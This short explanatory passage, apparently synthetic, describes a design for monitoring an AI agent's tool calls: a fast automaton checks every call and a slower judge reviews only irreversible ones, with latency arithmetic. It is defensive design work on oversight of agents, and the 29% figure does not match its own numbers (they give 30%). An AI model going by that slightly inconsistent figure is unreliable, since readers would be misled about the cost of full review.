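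An engineer can combine the methods by having a fast automaton check every call and making only irreversible calls wait for a slower judge. If one call in twenty is irreversible and the judge takes half a second, the average delay is 25 ms per call. At 0.6 calls per second, that slows the agent by about 1.5%, compared with 29% if every call waits for the judge.
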